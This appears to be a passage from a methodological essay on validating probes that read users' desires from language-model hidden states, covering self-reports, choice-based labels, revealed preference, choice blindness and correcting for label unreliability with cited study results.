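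The open feedback, which averages 29 words, is the closest record of what someone wanted in that situation, because people could describe something that no model offered. But they wrote it after reading the replies, and about the whole conversation, so it isn't a clean label for what they wanted when they sent the opening message. Some of it also reflects the experiment. Kirk and colleagues limited replies to about 50 words, so a complaint about a short answer may be weak evidence of what that person wants from a normal chatbot. They also asked participants to devote two conversations to their values and two to something controversial. Someone testing a chatbot's opinion on abortion may not want the same things as someone who needs help with it.

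The survey fields are better for testing probes that are supposed to measure a lasting preference, such as a liking for blunt answers. The probe's average output over a person's conversations should agree with the instructions that person wrote for an AI. A probe could pass this test and still be wrong about most individual messages.

### Asking whether the decoded desire is right

A researcher can also decode the desire first and then ask the person, "It seems you wanted reassurance. Is that right?" This takes seconds and could run inside an ordinary chatbot. But the question is leading, so the person may agree even when the decoded desire is wrong.

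Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, measured what such answers add in two preregistered experiments. In one, 450 people judged moral dilemmas, and in the other, 449 people chose films. Each person made 20 choices between two options. A language model had proposed ten qualities on which the options differ, such as a film's emotional depth, and the researchers had found a direction for each quality in the vectors of a sentence encoder (a model that turns a text into a single vector). They represented a person's preferences as ten weights, θ, one for each quality.

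In two of the three conditions, each choice led to three inferences on the screen, for example that the person loves emotional depth. One group could keep or delete each inference, and another could change its level, from "prefer to skip" up to "love". The researchers then chose the θ that minimizes

misfit to the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

Here θ̄ summarises the person's corrections. In the keep-or-delete group, it is the average of the inferences shown, with deleted ones counting as zero. The λ term keeps the weights small, and μ determines how strongly the corrections affect the result. When μ is 0, the model learns from choices alone.

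Wojtowicz and colleagues compared this model with a version that sets μ to 0. They measured how often each model predicted a choice it had not been trained on, and which model's summaries people preferred.

| Experiment | What people could do | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Preference for the summary that used corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral dilemmas | keep or delete | +4.5 | +0.47 |
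| Moral dilemmas | change the level | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films | keep or delete | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films | change the level | +2.6 | +1.37 |

The preferences are on a signed six-point scale, where positive numbers favour the model that used the corrections. All four preferences and three of the four changes in accuracy are statistically significant. Letting people keep or delete inferences about films did not significantly change accuracy (−0.7), but people clearly preferred the resulting summaries. They also rated the prediction from the model that used the corrections as more accurate on a pair of films where the two models tended to disagree.

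The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because people saw summaries made with the settings in use during the experiment, while the accuracy figures come from settings the researchers tuned afterwards. The preference is also somewhat circular, because people were judging a summary built partly from statements they had just approved. Still, this directly shows that people can endorse an account of their preferences that predicts their choices no better. The experiments did not read a chatbot's hidden states, but the problem would apply equally to a probe.

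*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) asks people about much larger desires. It describes a system called Tempo, which takes screenshots of a person's computer use and has a language model infer their "strivings", meaning long-term goals such as building a stable home for a growing family. Tempo groups what happens on the screen into actions, actions into activities, and activities into strivings. Fourteen people used it for a week and then rated the strivings it inferred. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average accuracy rating was 1.25, and 80 per cent of strivings got at least 1.

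The accuracy ratings did little to separate the full system from two cut-down versions. One lacked the description of their circumstances that participants had written at the start, and the other also lacked the hierarchy of actions and activities. For both, 79 per cent of strivings got at least 1 for accuracy. All three versions may really have been accurate, but ratings on other questions did differ. When participants rated whether a striving reflected their priorities and not merely what they happened to do, 87 per cent from the full system got a positive rating, compared with 73 per cent without the self-description. "Is this accurate?" may be too easy a question for a researcher who wants to know which of two probes is better.

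Sapkota and colleagues also noticed that several participants accepted strivings without checking the evidence, because the system had told them something validating. Others objected, including one who rejected the claim that they were changing careers to become a software engineer, which is the kind of claim a person can easily check.

### Known failures and how to test for them

Even someone who tries to answer honestly may not know what they want. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked to explain a judgement often pick a plausible cause instead of consulting any memory of how they reached it. They are right when the real cause happens to be both conspicuous and plausible.

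Some of the evidence concerns people's states as well as their explanations. In one experiment, people took two rounds of electric shocks. During the second round, those with a poor reason to accept it learned faster and had weaker skin responses than those with a good reason, as though the shocks hurt less, but they did not report significantly less pain. Wilson and Dunn's later review, *Self-Knowledge*, also lists attitudes among the things that can be inaccessible to consciousness.

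This is a reason to ask people what they want rather than why. Answering "Would you rather have heard that you were right, or what a stranger honestly thought?" requires less self-analysis than answering "What were your reasons for sending this message?", which is close to the question in *ThoughtTrace*. It also helps to check that the reports predict something else about the person, as Jin and colleagues did with the next message, because a report that predicts nothing may be only a plausible story.

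Choice blindness is a more awkward problem for anyone who shows people a decoded desire. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected. Participants failed to notice conspicuous mismatches and explained why they had chosen the face they were handed. According to the British Psychological Society's account, interviews afterwards suggested that participants had not just been too polite to mention the swap. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found similar results with jam and tea. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

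A decoded desire that is wrong resembles the wrong photograph. Suppose that people always accept a correct one and object to a wrong one with probability d. If the probe is right for a share r of people, the share who say yes is

yes = r + (1 − r)(1 − d)

If d is one third, a probe that is right half the time gets a yes from 83 per cent of people. A coin toss between "comfort" and "a verdict" could do as well. Nobody knows whether people are as inattentive to statements about their desires as they are to jam, but a researcher can find out by recording what each person wants before showing them anything, then later showing some of them the opposite. The share of that group who object is an estimate of d, and rearranging the formula gives r = 1 − (1 − yes)/d. If half of them object to the planted errors and 80 per cent of people accept the probe's outputs, the probe is right for only about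 60 per cent. The researcher should explain the deception to participants afterwards.

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Wanting an honest verdict sounds more mature than wanting reassurance, so people who hoped for reassurance may underreport it. Kirk and colleagues mention that PRISM participants may similarly have claimed to care about safety because researchers were watching. Private notes reduce the pressure to look good to the chatbot, but not to the researchers. In the *ThoughtTrace* tutorial, participants learned that the researchers would evaluate the quality of their thoughts, which may have encouraged them to write more presentable ones.

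A better question makes both answers respectable: "Some people who send a message like this want support, and others want criticism. Which did you want?" To measure the remaining bias, a researcher could randomly assign people to answer anonymously or in an interview. If far more people admit to wanting support anonymously than in an interview, the interview answers are poor labels.

Having to write down a thought can also change it. Jin and colleagues point out that someone who expects to write down what they want may settle on a clearer or more extreme desire, since a muddled one is harder to put into words. Being watched also changed behavior in the strivings study, where one participant worked harder than usual and another blocked WhatsApp. A few participants said they became less aware of being observed during the week, so longer studies may help.

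Taking notes may make people's desires unusually easy for a probe to read from their messages. Researchers can check for this with a comparison group that chats without taking notes and answers one unexpected question at the end. If a probe trained on the note-takers does much worse on this group, the note-taking probably contributed to its original score. Asking about a few randomly chosen messages instead of every message would also give people less reason to write with the notes in mind.

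The last problem is flattery. In the Barnum effect, people think a vague personality description is specifically about them. "You want to be heard, but you also value honesty" would suit almost everyone who asks about a family quarrel. Sapkota and colleagues cite the effect as one reason for caution about their participants' approval. Their cut-down versions of Tempo can't be used to measure the effect, because all three described the same person from the same screenshots.

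The remedy is to show each person both their own profile and a stranger's, without saying which is which, and compare the share of statements they accept from each. If people accept 80 per cent of statements about themselves and 70 per cent of statements about a stranger, only the 10-point gap is evidence that the profile contains something personal.

A simple design can cancel out the flattery. Each participant rates their own profile and one other participant's, and each profile is rated by its owner and one other participant. Suppose that a rating is the sum of three parts: how generous the person is, how appealing the profile is to people in general, and how well it fits this particular person. Subtracting the average rating of other people's profiles from the average rating of people's own then cancels generosity, because the same people gave both sets of ratings, and general appeal,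 because both sets cover the same profiles. What remains is the difference in fit. This fails if people give nearly everything the top mark, because a good fit then can't raise the rating.

When the probe outputs a single desire, many strangers will have the same one, and showing someone two identical outputs reveals nothing. A researcher can instead pair someone whose output was "comfort" with someone whose output was "a verdict", and show both outputs to both people. The two should have written about similar things, because someone who asked about a wedding will recognise their own profile beside one that mentions a tax return, even if the probe detects nothing about what either person wanted.

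## Using people's choices as the label

Someone who tells a researcher that they want an honest verdict may still choose the comforting reply when offered both. Economists have long trusted the choice. In 1938, Paul Samuelson complained that the theory of consumer choice still showed traces of utility, a psychological quantity that by then explained behaviour only in a circular way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), he proposed to define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. Under this idea, called revealed preference, a shopper who buys apples when they could have had pears for the same money has revealed a preference for apples.

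The idea needs some constraint, since otherwise any behaviour would reveal a preference. The usual one is the weak axiom of revealed preference: a person who picks X over Y when both are available never picks Y over X on another occasion. If someone's choices from every possible set of options obey the axiom, a ranking from best to worst can summarise them.

A validator can make two kinds of label from people's choices. The reply a person picks for one of their own messages labels what they wanted in that situation. A number fitted to many of their choices, such as how much they value frankness relative to comfort, labels a general tendency.

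### Fitting one person's choices

Real people sometimes break the axiom by carelessness or a change of mood, so researchers usually fit a model that allows for some randomness. In the logit model, the probability of choosing a over b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b))))

where u is the utility of each option to this person. With equal utilities the probability is 0.5. With a lead of 1 it is 0.73, and with a lead of 3 it is 0.95. The formula follows if an option's appeal at the moment of choice is its utility plus a random disturbance with a suitable distribution, and the person takes whichever option appeals more. *Demand and willingness-to-pay for bed nets in Tanzania* uses the same kind of model to work out what people would pay for nets, with utility as a linear function of a net's attributes.

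Suppose that raters have scored some chatbot replies for frankness (F) and comfort (C), and that a reply's utility to the wedding writer is u = w·F + C. The weight w is the number of points of comfort this person would give up for one more point of frankness. They choose between five pairs of replies:

| Pair | How much franker reply a is | How much less comforting it is | Person picks | Fitted probability of picking a |
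| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | a | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | a | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | b | 0.52 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | a | 0.76 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | b | 0.29 |

The value of w that makes these five picks most probable is about 2.1, so the person seems to value frankness about twice as much as comfort. But the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 3.7, so five choices are too few to establish that frankness counts for more than comfort (w above 1). If the same pattern held over fifteen choices, the interval would narrow to between 1.2 and 3.0.

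Some choices narrow the interval much more than others. A pair adds information in proportion to (ΔF)²·p(1 − p), where ΔF is the difference in frankness and p is the probability of picking a. Pair 4 provides nearly half of the information in the table and pair 1 only a tenth, although ΔF is the same in both. Almost anyone who moderately likes frankness would pick a in pair 1, so the researcher learns little from that choice.

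Other features of the replies also have to vary independently. If the franker reply is always longer, w also reflects the person's taste for length.

Another limitation is that the formula uses only the difference between the two utilities. Adding 5 to both doesn't change the probability, so someone who liked both replies can have the same choice probabilities as someone who hated both. Market researchers often include a "none of these" option for this reason, and a validator could do the same.

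### Real and hypothetical choices

*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they paid, or committed to pay, when the money was real. The hypothetical figure was 21 per cent higher on average. This gap, called hypothetical bias, was about 10 percentage points larger when people chose between whole products, an indirect method, than when they named a price, although many marketing researchers had expected it to be smaller. The w in the example above comes from the same kind of indirect method.

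One reason may be that people skip practical questions when nothing is at stake. In an experiment from *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*, participants who made hypothetical decisions were less likely to report having considered whether they needed the product, and gave more attention to the artist who made it. Similarly, people might overestimate how much they want criticism from a chatbot when they won't actually receive any.

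But the gap doesn't always appear. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2023) gave four standard tests of risk-taking to private investors, professional investors and students, and found no significant difference between those who played for money and those who didn't.

Hypothetical choices that make people look alike may be a bigger problem for a probe than the average gap, because they leave it little to predict. If everyone overstated their taste for frankness by 21 per cent, the same people would still be above the median, and a probe that sorts people into high and low would work just as well. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,195 people decided how to divide money with someone who had no say. Hypothetical answers varied less than real ones and clustered around the equal split, and a repeat with 308 people and higher stakes gave the same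 result.

To give many choices real consequences without paying for all of them, researchers usually draw one at random at the end and carry it out. *Can immersive virtual reality be an alternative world* describes this procedure for groceries, where participants make a series of choices and then buy the product they picked in the choice that was drawn. Since any choice could be the one that counts, people have a reason to take each seriously.

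People who have read two chatbot replies in full have already received both, so they give up nothing by picking one. A researcher could instead offer short descriptions, such as "a frank opinion" and "some support", and deliver only the reply that the person picked. In PRISM, the model with the highest-rated opening reply continued the conversation, which gave participants some reason to rate the replies honestly.

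### Predicting choices in one task from another

In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to read choice-based labels from hidden states. They recruited 601 Americans through Prolific for 12 tasks from experimental psychology, in four categories. Bandit tasks involve learning by trial and error which option pays best. Tradeoff tasks involve risk or delay, structure tasks involve classifying or estimating things, and social tasks involve dividing money or contributing to a shared pot. Each person did all three tasks from two randomly assigned categories, and together they made more than 260,000 decisions.

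The researchers trained the language model Qwen3-8B on an older collection of psychological experiments and called the result Centaur, after an earlier model trained on the same collection. They then trained it further on 80 per cent of the new participants to get Cross-Centaur. The model receives a description of one task, a record of what a person did in it, and a description of a target task, and predicts what the same person did in the target task. Only the person's actions count towards the training loss, so the model isn't rewarded for predicting the feedback the person received.

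For the probes, Asano and colleagues gave each person a score on each task, such as the share of gambles in which they took the riskier lottery. The label was whether the score was above the median, so chance is about 0.5. They averaged the hidden states of the final layer over the prompt and trained a separate small neural network for each target task. This is the accuracy on Cross-Centaur's hidden states:

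| Category of the target task | History from the same task | History from a related task | History from an unrelated task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandit | 0.734 | 0.634 | 0.609 |
| Tradeoff | 0.760 | 0.749 | 0.477 |
| Structure | 0.633 | 0.567 | 0.632 |
| Social | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.553 |

A related task is another task from the same category. The tradeoff category includes a task about waiting for money, but the researchers list no score for it among their probe targets, so the tradeoff row covers only willingness to take risks.

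The same-task column is at least partly circular. The label for the lottery task comes from all 20 of a person's choices in it, and in this column the model has just read choices from that task. A probe can succeed by detecting a tally of the choices in the prompt, without any information about what the person would do next. Plain Qwen3-8B, which was not trained on human choices, scored 0.759 on the tradeoff tasks, almost the same as Cross-Centaur's 0.760.

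The 0.749 from a related task is much better evidence, because the choices in the prompt and the choices behind the label come from different tasks. Plain Qwen3-8B scored only 0.531 here, and Centaur 0.542. So Cross-Centaur's training on linked choices made a general liking for risk much easier to read, and it is probably harder to find in an ordinary chatbot.

Accuracy on risk fell to 0.477, no better than guessing, when the history came from an unrelated task. This result deserves more weight than a figure from Asano and colleagues that seems to conflict with it. The figure shows hidden states from a bandit task lining up with people's risk-taking in a card game once the prompt describes the game. But they made it by fitting a linear probe to the participants' scores, and they report no accuracy for that probe on held-out people. Only about 105 people did tasks from both categories, while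 each hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a linear probe could produce a neat gradient from noise.

To check that the model was using information about the individual, the researchers swapped in another participant's history and left the target choices unchanged. They report this control for the model's predictions of the choices, but not for the probes. They measured average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives more probability to what the person did. For tradeoff tasks with history from a related task, it was 0.802 with the person's own history, 0.877 with someone else's, and 0.913 with no history. Using the person's own history instead of a stranger's gave a real but modest gain, raising the typical (geometric mean) probability of the recorded action from about 42 to 45 per cent. With history from an unrelated task, the figures were 0.656 for the person's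 own and 0.658 for a stranger's, so it hardly mattered whose history it was.

The same swap would be a good test of a probe. If the researcher feeds in a stranger's history and keeps the original person's label, accuracy should drop to about 0.5. If it stays higher, the probe's score comes from something other than the individual. Asano and colleagues also don't report how they divided people between training and testing the probes, which makes the 0.749 harder to interpret.

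None of these labels quite measures a desire. The bandit and structure scores measure how well people did, and they can be predicted from an unrelated task, perhaps only because both depend on care or general ability. The risk scores look more like preferences, but the payment scheme makes them hard to interpret. Everyone received £5, and the 50 people with the most points on one randomly drawn task received another £3. Playing safe rarely produces one of the highest totals, so if participants knew about the bonus, even a cautious person who wanted it had good reason to gamble and could be mislabelled as risk-seeking.

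For a frankness probe, a person's choice is a good label only for situations like the one in which they made it. For example, someone's choice between comments on a draft report may be very weak evidence of what they want to hear about their sister's wedding.

### Choices pooled from many people

Much larger collections of choices exist because AI companies use them to train chatbots. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) used 40,000 examples from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which a person saw two replies to the same conversation and chose one. Kirin ran both versions of each conversation through Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a "looped" model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. Kirin then averaged the model's hidden states over the last 384 tokens of each version, including the reply, and trained a linear probe on the difference between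 the averages for the chosen and rejected versions.

This probe is a logit choice model. It treats v·h as the utility of a reply, with the same weights v for everyone, and scores a pair of replies by the difference, v·h(a) − v·h(b). It picked the preferred reply in 61.5 per cent of 8,000 held-out pairs, compared with 51.8 per cent for always picking the longer reply and 64.9 per cent for a small nonlinear network.

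An earlier version of the study reported far better results because of two errors that anyone working with pairs could make. A separate network that compares two replies appeared to be 95.2 per cent accurate, but Kirin had put the preferred reply first in every test pair, and the network had learned to favour whichever reply came first. When Kirin put the preferred reply second, the accuracy dropped to 19.2 per cent. Averaging its scores from both orders gave an accuracy of 64.7 per cent. The linear probe had scored 84.5 per cent because its test set contained mirror images of pairs from its training set.

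Kirin used no information about who made each choice, and split the data by pair rather than by person. The labels therefore reflect the choices of a pool of annotators, and the probe learns what that pool tends to like. Pooled choices can't distinguish between very different populations. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators choose the more comforting of two replies. The pooled data would look the same whether each annotator would pick comfort six times out of ten, or 60 per cent of them always want comfort and the other 40 per cent never do. In the first population, nobody could predict an individual's pick with more than 60 per cent accuracy, but in the second, someone who knew each person's past choices could predict nearly all of them.

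To separate the two, a researcher needs several choices from each person and a record of who made them. The researcher can then fit separate weights for each person on some of those choices and check whether they predict that person's other choices better than the shared weights do.

A more basic mismatch between this study and a desire probe is that both versions of a pair contain the same user message. Subtracting one hidden state from the other therefore removes most of what the model computed about the user and leaves mainly information about the replies. The 61.5 per cent is evidence that hidden states contain some information about which replies people like, which differs from what the sender of a message wants. A probe of the wedding writer's desire would have to read the hidden state at the end of the message, before any reply exists, and predict which kind of reply that writer will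 pick.

### From the choice back to the desire

Even when a validator uses real stakes and keeps a record for each person, a choice can have several explanations. If the wedding writer picks the comforting reply, they may have wanted comfort. They may instead have wanted a verdict but expected the frank reply to be cruel, or they may have clicked on the first option out of habit. The frank reply may have been behind a paywall or taken five minutes to read. Or the writer may have wanted a reply that was both kind and frank, but wasn't offered one.

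Some of these explanations are easy to test. The researcher can randomise which reply comes first, give both the same length and price, and add a "neither" option. But the set of options can also change what a choice means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the bowl, but would take it if there were also an orange. She likes apples equally in both cases. Similarly, a person offered "support" or "the honest truth" may pick the truth because the wording makes support look cowardly.

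Some economists would reply that they aren't concerned with anything behind the choice. If preferences are just patterns of choice, a record of choices can't misrepresent them, and a probe that predicts the choices needs no further validation. This view is consistent, and it is enough for a company that only wants to predict clicks, but a developer who tells users "you want reassurance" is making a claim about their state of mind. According to the same encyclopedia, most economists did not follow Samuelson that far, and the view that preferences are mental rankings seems to dominate in economics and psychology today.

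The standard way to keep choices as evidence about the mind is to model beliefs and constraints together with wants. The comforting reply can serve as the zero point for utility. Let p be the probability, in the person's own opinion, that a frank reply would be useful rather than cruel, let v be the value to them of a useful one, and let a cruel one be worth −4. The utility of choosing the frank reply is then p·v − 4(1 − p). Here are three people who fit the same record of choices:

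| Belief that a frank reply would be useful (p) | Value of a useful frank reply (v) | Utility of choosing it | Share of choices for frankness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | −0.67 | −1 | 27% |
| 0.50 | 2 | −1 | 27% |
| 0.25 | 8 | −1 | 27% |

The person in the top row trusts the chatbot but would rather not have its verdict, while the person in the bottom row badly wants a verdict but expects an insult. More choices between the same two options would not distinguish them, because what they pick depends only on total utility. The joint model makes this problem explicit but can't solve it from the choices alone.

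Evidence about people's beliefs from another source helps. A researcher can ask people how likely they think a frank reply is to be useful, although this brings back the weaknesses of self-reports. The researcher can also have everyone read the same sample of frank replies to other people's messages, which makes participants' expectations more similar. Varying p deliberately is better still. For example, the researcher could truthfully tell some participants that earlier readers found nine in ten of the frank replies useful, and tell others, about a different set of replies, that the figure was five in ten. If people believe these numbers, their choices under the two conditions are enough to solve for both v and how much they want to avoid a cruel reply, which the table assumed to be 4. Showing both replies in full would also remove most of the uncertainty, but then the choice would no longer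 have stakes.

Even people with accurate beliefs may choose things they wish they didn't want. The wedding writer may click on the comforting reply every evening and be annoyed with themselves for needing it. A researcher could look for this kind of conflict by letting people commit in advance. If the writer sets the chatbot to "always be frank with me" on Monday and overrides the setting on Tuesday night, Tuesday's choice is the better label for what they wanted when they sent Tuesday's message, while Monday's is closer to a considered preference. Researchers should not expect a probe trained on one kind of choice to predict the other.

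## Allowing for people's own inconsistency

Someone who overrides their own frankness setting a day after choosing it may have changed their mind. But people also give different answers when nothing has changed, because they misread the question, waver between two options or click carelessly. If someone is asked twice about the same message and answers "comfort" the first time and "a verdict" the second, a probe that gives one output for that message can match only one of the answers.

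People don't repeat their own labels consistently, so even a perfect probe would score below 100 per cent against them. The reliability limit is the best score any method could reach against such labels. It is separate from the input ceiling, which comes from what the message leaves out. An accuracy of 66 per cent is poor if the reliability limit is 95 per cent, but close to the best possible if the limit is 68 per cent.

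### How often people repeat their answers

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues measured this consistency in 1,052 American adults. Participants talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. They then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of attitudes and circumstances) and a 44-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

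The researchers also had a language model imitate each participant and compared its answers with the person's. In the revised paper, that model is Claude Opus 5.5. The study has no probe, and it measured attitudes, personality and choices rather than desires, but few studies of language models have such a thorough retest. For 200 of the participants, it gives these figures:

| Measure | Agreement with own answers two weeks later |
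| --- | --- |
| General Social Survey, same answer | 0.80 |
| Big Five items, same answer | 0.58 |
| Big Five trait scores, correlation across people | 0.88 |
| Economic games, same choice | 0.53 |
| Economic games, correlation across people | 0.44 |

The 0.58 understates how consistent people were, because moving from 4 to 5 on a five-point scale counts as a different answer. Each trait score also averages about nine items, so much of the error from careless answers cancels out. The games have no such averaging. People changed nearly half of their choices, and those who gave more than others the first time were only somewhat more likely to do so again.

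Park and colleagues also report a retest correlation of 0.90 for the same games. They correlated each person's five choices with that person's five choices two weeks later. The figure is high largely because some games lead nearly everyone to hand over more money than others do. The same effect could raise measured consistency when validating a desire probe. If almost everyone who writes about a bereavement wants comfort and almost nobody who writes about a tax return does, people will look very consistent across a mixture of the two topics. To find out how consistently people differ from one another, a validator has to compare people who wrote about similar things.

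Consistency also depends on what the question is about. The two-week correlation averaged 0.97 for four demographic questions but 0.70 for attitudes to race and immigration. A probe of age or gender therefore needs almost no allowance for inconsistency. A desire is probably more like an attitude or a choice in a game, so a probe of desires would need a larger allowance.

### Turning self-consistency into a limit

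Before collecting their data, Park and colleagues planned to divide each simulation's accuracy by the participants' self-consistency. The 1,052 participants repeated 79.5 per cent of their survey answers. The best prompted simulation, which was given each person's interview and their answers to other survey questions, matched 72.8 per cent. The ratio is 0.92, where 1 means the simulation predicts people's answers as well as they repeat them. The revised paper still gives this ratio in its supplement, but the main text now reports accuracy and self-consistency side by side.

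That is better practice, partly because the ratio makes weak predictors look good. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question scores 59.3 per cent, which becomes 0.75 when divided by 79.5, although the method uses no information about any individual. The best prompted simulation has a ratio of 0.92, but its score is only about two thirds of the way from 59.3 to 79.5.

A method can also score higher than a person's self-consistency, which the ratio treats as the highest possible score. Suppose that each time someone is asked, they answer "comfort" with probability q, where q is at least 0.5, and "a verdict" otherwise. They repeat themselves with probability q² + (1 − q)², while a method that always outputs "comfort" is right with probability q. When q is 0.9, the person repeats themselves 82 per cent of the time, but the method is right 90 per cent of the time.

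If people repeat a two-option answer 80 per cent of the time, the reliability limit is between 80 and 89 per cent. It is 89 per cent if everyone is equally inconsistent, and 80 per cent if six people in ten always repeat their answer and the other four answer at random. For a few survey questions, Park and colleagues' older simulations, built with GPT-4o, had ratios as high as 1.05.

High agreement can also occur by chance. If everyone picks "information" at random nine times out of ten, people repeat themselves 82 per cent of the time, even though there are no lasting differences between them for a probe to find. Kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, would then be 0. For the Big Five items, where participants repeated 57 per cent of their answers overall, kappa was 0.41.

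### Correcting a correlation for noisy labels

When the label is a score on a scale, there is a standard allowance for noise, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Let T be how much a person wants frankness in general, let L = T + E be the label, where E is error, and let P be the probe's output. If E is unrelated to both T and P, the noise adds nothing to the covariance between the probe and the label, but it does make the labels more spread out:

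corr(P, L) = corr(P, T) × σ_T / σ_L

Here σ_T and σ_L are the standard deviations of the desire and the label. Now ask everyone again and call the second label L′. If its error is of the same size and unrelated to the rest, the retest correlation r is

r = corr(L, L′) = σ_T² / σ_L²

Substituting √r for σ_T / σ_L gives Spearman's correction for attenuation:

corr(P, T) = corr(P, L) / √r

The square root appears because the retest compares two noisy labels, while the probe's score involves only one. The retest correlation in the economic games was 0.44, so even a perfect reading of the stable trait would correlate at most √0.44 ≈ 0.66 with a single measurement. Dividing by that ceiling would correct a probe's observed correlation of 0.40 to 0.40 / 0.66 ≈ 0.60.

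The correction can also show that simulations would predict people's choices poorly even if those choices were consistent. Within each game, Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations correlated only 0.11 with how much people gave, sent or contributed. Correcting for noise in both the people and the simulations raised this only to 0.19.

Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, repeats an earlier review's warnings that corrected correlations are not directly comparable with uncorrected ones, are unsuitable for significance tests, and don't replace precise measurement. A validator should therefore report both figures and, where possible, collect more labels from each person. Averaging k equally good labels raises the reliability from r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.44, four labels give 0.76, and the highest possible correlation rises from 0.66 to 0.87. But averaging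 labels from four different weeks is appropriate only if the probe is meant to measure a lasting taste.

*An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out that the correction is valid only if the true values are the only correlated quantities. Suppose that a bad day makes someone write a sadder message and also tick "comfort" more firmly. Part of the probe's observed correlation then comes from predicting the error. If the probe correlates 0.30 with the person's lasting desire and 0.27 with the error, the observed correlation is still 0.40, and the correction still raises it to 0.60, twice the true figure.

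A small retest can also make a probe look better than it is. If the 0.44 came from 50 people, its 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.18 to 0.64. The corrected value of an observed 0.40 could then be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.93, before allowing for uncertainty in the 0.40.

Researchers sometimes also divide by the square root of the predictor's own reliability, as Park and colleagues did. This estimates how strongly the predictions and the person's answers would be related if both were measured without noise. It is the wrong figure for judging a probe, because it discounts errors the probe actually makes. On the General Social Survey, Claude Opus 5.5 was about four percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o, but the two models were indistinguishable after correcting for inconsistency in both the people's answers and the models' predictions. GPT-4o's answers varied more from one run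 to the next, so it received a larger correction.

### Telling noise from a change of mind

A retest correlation is the product of the reliability of each measurement and the stability of what it measures. A two-week correlation of 0.44 could come from a very noisy question about a desire that never changes (0.44 × 1), or equally from a good question about a desire that changes a lot (0.88 × 0.5).

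For a probe of what someone wants right now, the correction should use the question's reliability rather than the two-week figure. If that reliability is 0.88, a perfect probe of the momentary desire could reach a correlation of √0.88 ≈ 0.94 with a label from the same moment, so an observed 0.40 should be corrected to only 0.43. Using the two-week figure would raise it to 0.60, because this would count every real change of mind as an error in the label.

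Two weeks seems short enough that survey attitudes change little. Park and colleagues compared their two-week retest with earlier reliability estimates by Hout and Hastings. Those estimates came from panels questioned three times, two years apart, and used a method that separates error from real change. On 131 shared questions, the two-week correlation averaged 0.81 and the reliability estimate averaged 0.73. Real change would have pushed the correlation below the reliability estimate. Park and colleagues conclude that attitudes changed little, and that some people may have remembered their first answers or been more consistent because they filled in the survey online.

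Desires in a conversation can change much faster. The wedding writer may want comfort, get it, and then want to know what to say to their sister. Three measurements can separate this from noise. Suppose a researcher asks how much someone wants comfort at the start, middle and end of a conversation. If the question is equally reliable each time, the errors are unrelated, and each change depends only on the person's current desire, then

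reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first two answers, and so on. If neighbouring answers correlate 0.60 and the first and last correlate 0.45, the reliability is 0.36 / 0.45 = 0.80. The stability between neighbouring answers is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The formula can mislead if people remember their earlier answers, or if they drift back to a usual level after each change.

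The right interval for a retest depends on the desire. These are reasonable starting points:

| Desire | When to ask again | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the person wants from the next reply | within a minute or two, in different words, before the reply appears | they remember their first answer |
| What they want during a conversation | at the start, middle and end | the questions themselves affect the conversation |
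| A lasting taste, such as for frankness | after two weeks or more, about several messages | one unusual message dominates the answer |
| A considered preference | a week or so after a first answer that already followed reflection | they learn new facts in between |

For a considered preference, the researcher should take the first measurement after the person has reflected, because changes caused by reflection are not noise.

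### Combining a survey, a choice and a probe

A person can also be consistent within each method but inconsistent across methods. For example, they might always say they want frankness but always choose comfort. Repeating the same question can't detect this. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as agreement between two very similar attempts to measure a trait, and validity as agreement between two very different ones. They recommend measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

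Here is such a matrix, with invented numbers, for two desires: comfort and practical help. In the survey, people rate how much they wanted each. The choice scores come from the replies they picked, and two probes read the hidden state at the end of each message. Values in parentheses are reliabilities, and bold values compare the same desire across methods.

| | Comfort, survey | Help, survey | Comfort, choice | Help, choice | Comfort, probe | Help, probe |
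| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort, survey | (0.75) | | | | | |
| Help, survey | 0.22 | (0.75) | | | | |
| Comfort, choice | **0.56** | 0.11 | (0.55) | | | |
| Help, choice | 0.11 | **0.56** | 0.14 | (0.55) | | |
| Comfort, probe | **0.48** | 0.10 | **0.42** | 0.08 | (0.70) | |
| Help, probe | 0.10 | **0.48** | 0.08 | **0.42** | 0.11 | (0.70) |

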